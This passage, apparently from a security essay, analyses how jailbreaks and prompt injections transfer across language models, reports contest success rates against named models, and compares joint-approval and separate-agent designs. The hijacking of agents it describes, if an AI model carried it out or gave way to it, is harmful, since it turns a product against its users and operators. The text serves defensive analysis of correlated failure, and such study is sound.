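Cai and colleagues used the same Llama-based classifier for all three large models, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. A developer could test whether a shared base matters by training two classifiers on the same examples, one from the main model's base and one from a different base, and comparing how many of the jailbreaks that work on the main model each classifier misses. If the classifier with the shared base misses more, and the order reverses when the main model is built on the other base, the shared base is the likely cause.

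Using a different base model would probably reduce the overlap, but it may not be enough to stop transferred attacks. In experiments on image ensembles, networks with different architectures still failed on the same attacks until researchers trained them to fail differently. An attacker who copied that training regained much of the lost success rate.

### Many products on one model

When many products use the same model, an attacker can spread the effort of finding one attack over all of them. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each of 100 products. On average it works on one, whether or not the products share a model. If their failures are independent, the chance that it works on ten or more is below one in a million. If they all run the same model and respond identically, there is a 1% chance that it works on all 100.

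Variety reduces the risk of such a large failure, but it can increase the average damage if some alternatives are weaker. In the 2026 prompt-injection contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, if 100 products all used Claude Opus 4.5, moving half of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise the average number hijacked per attempt from 0.5 to 4.5.

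A 2017 competition on image classifiers gives a small example of a shared base network remaining robust to attack. Tramèr and colleagues released their defended network after the first round, so attackers could download it and target it directly. Most of the final entries built on it. One entry, which randomly altered each picture before passing it to the released network, still labelled at least 53.6% of pictures correctly under every attack. The overall winner, which used a new method for cleaning up altered pictures, had a higher average accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

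The effect of mixing models within one product depends on how they work together. Suppose each of three models falls to 5% of attacks, independently of the others. If all three must approve an action, only about 0.01% of attacks succeed. If each model runs its own agent and hijacking any one agent is enough, 14% succeed, compared with 5% if all three agents run the same model and fail together. A company that mixes models for security therefore has to make them check each other's actions, because giving each one separate powers gives attackers more chances to succeed.
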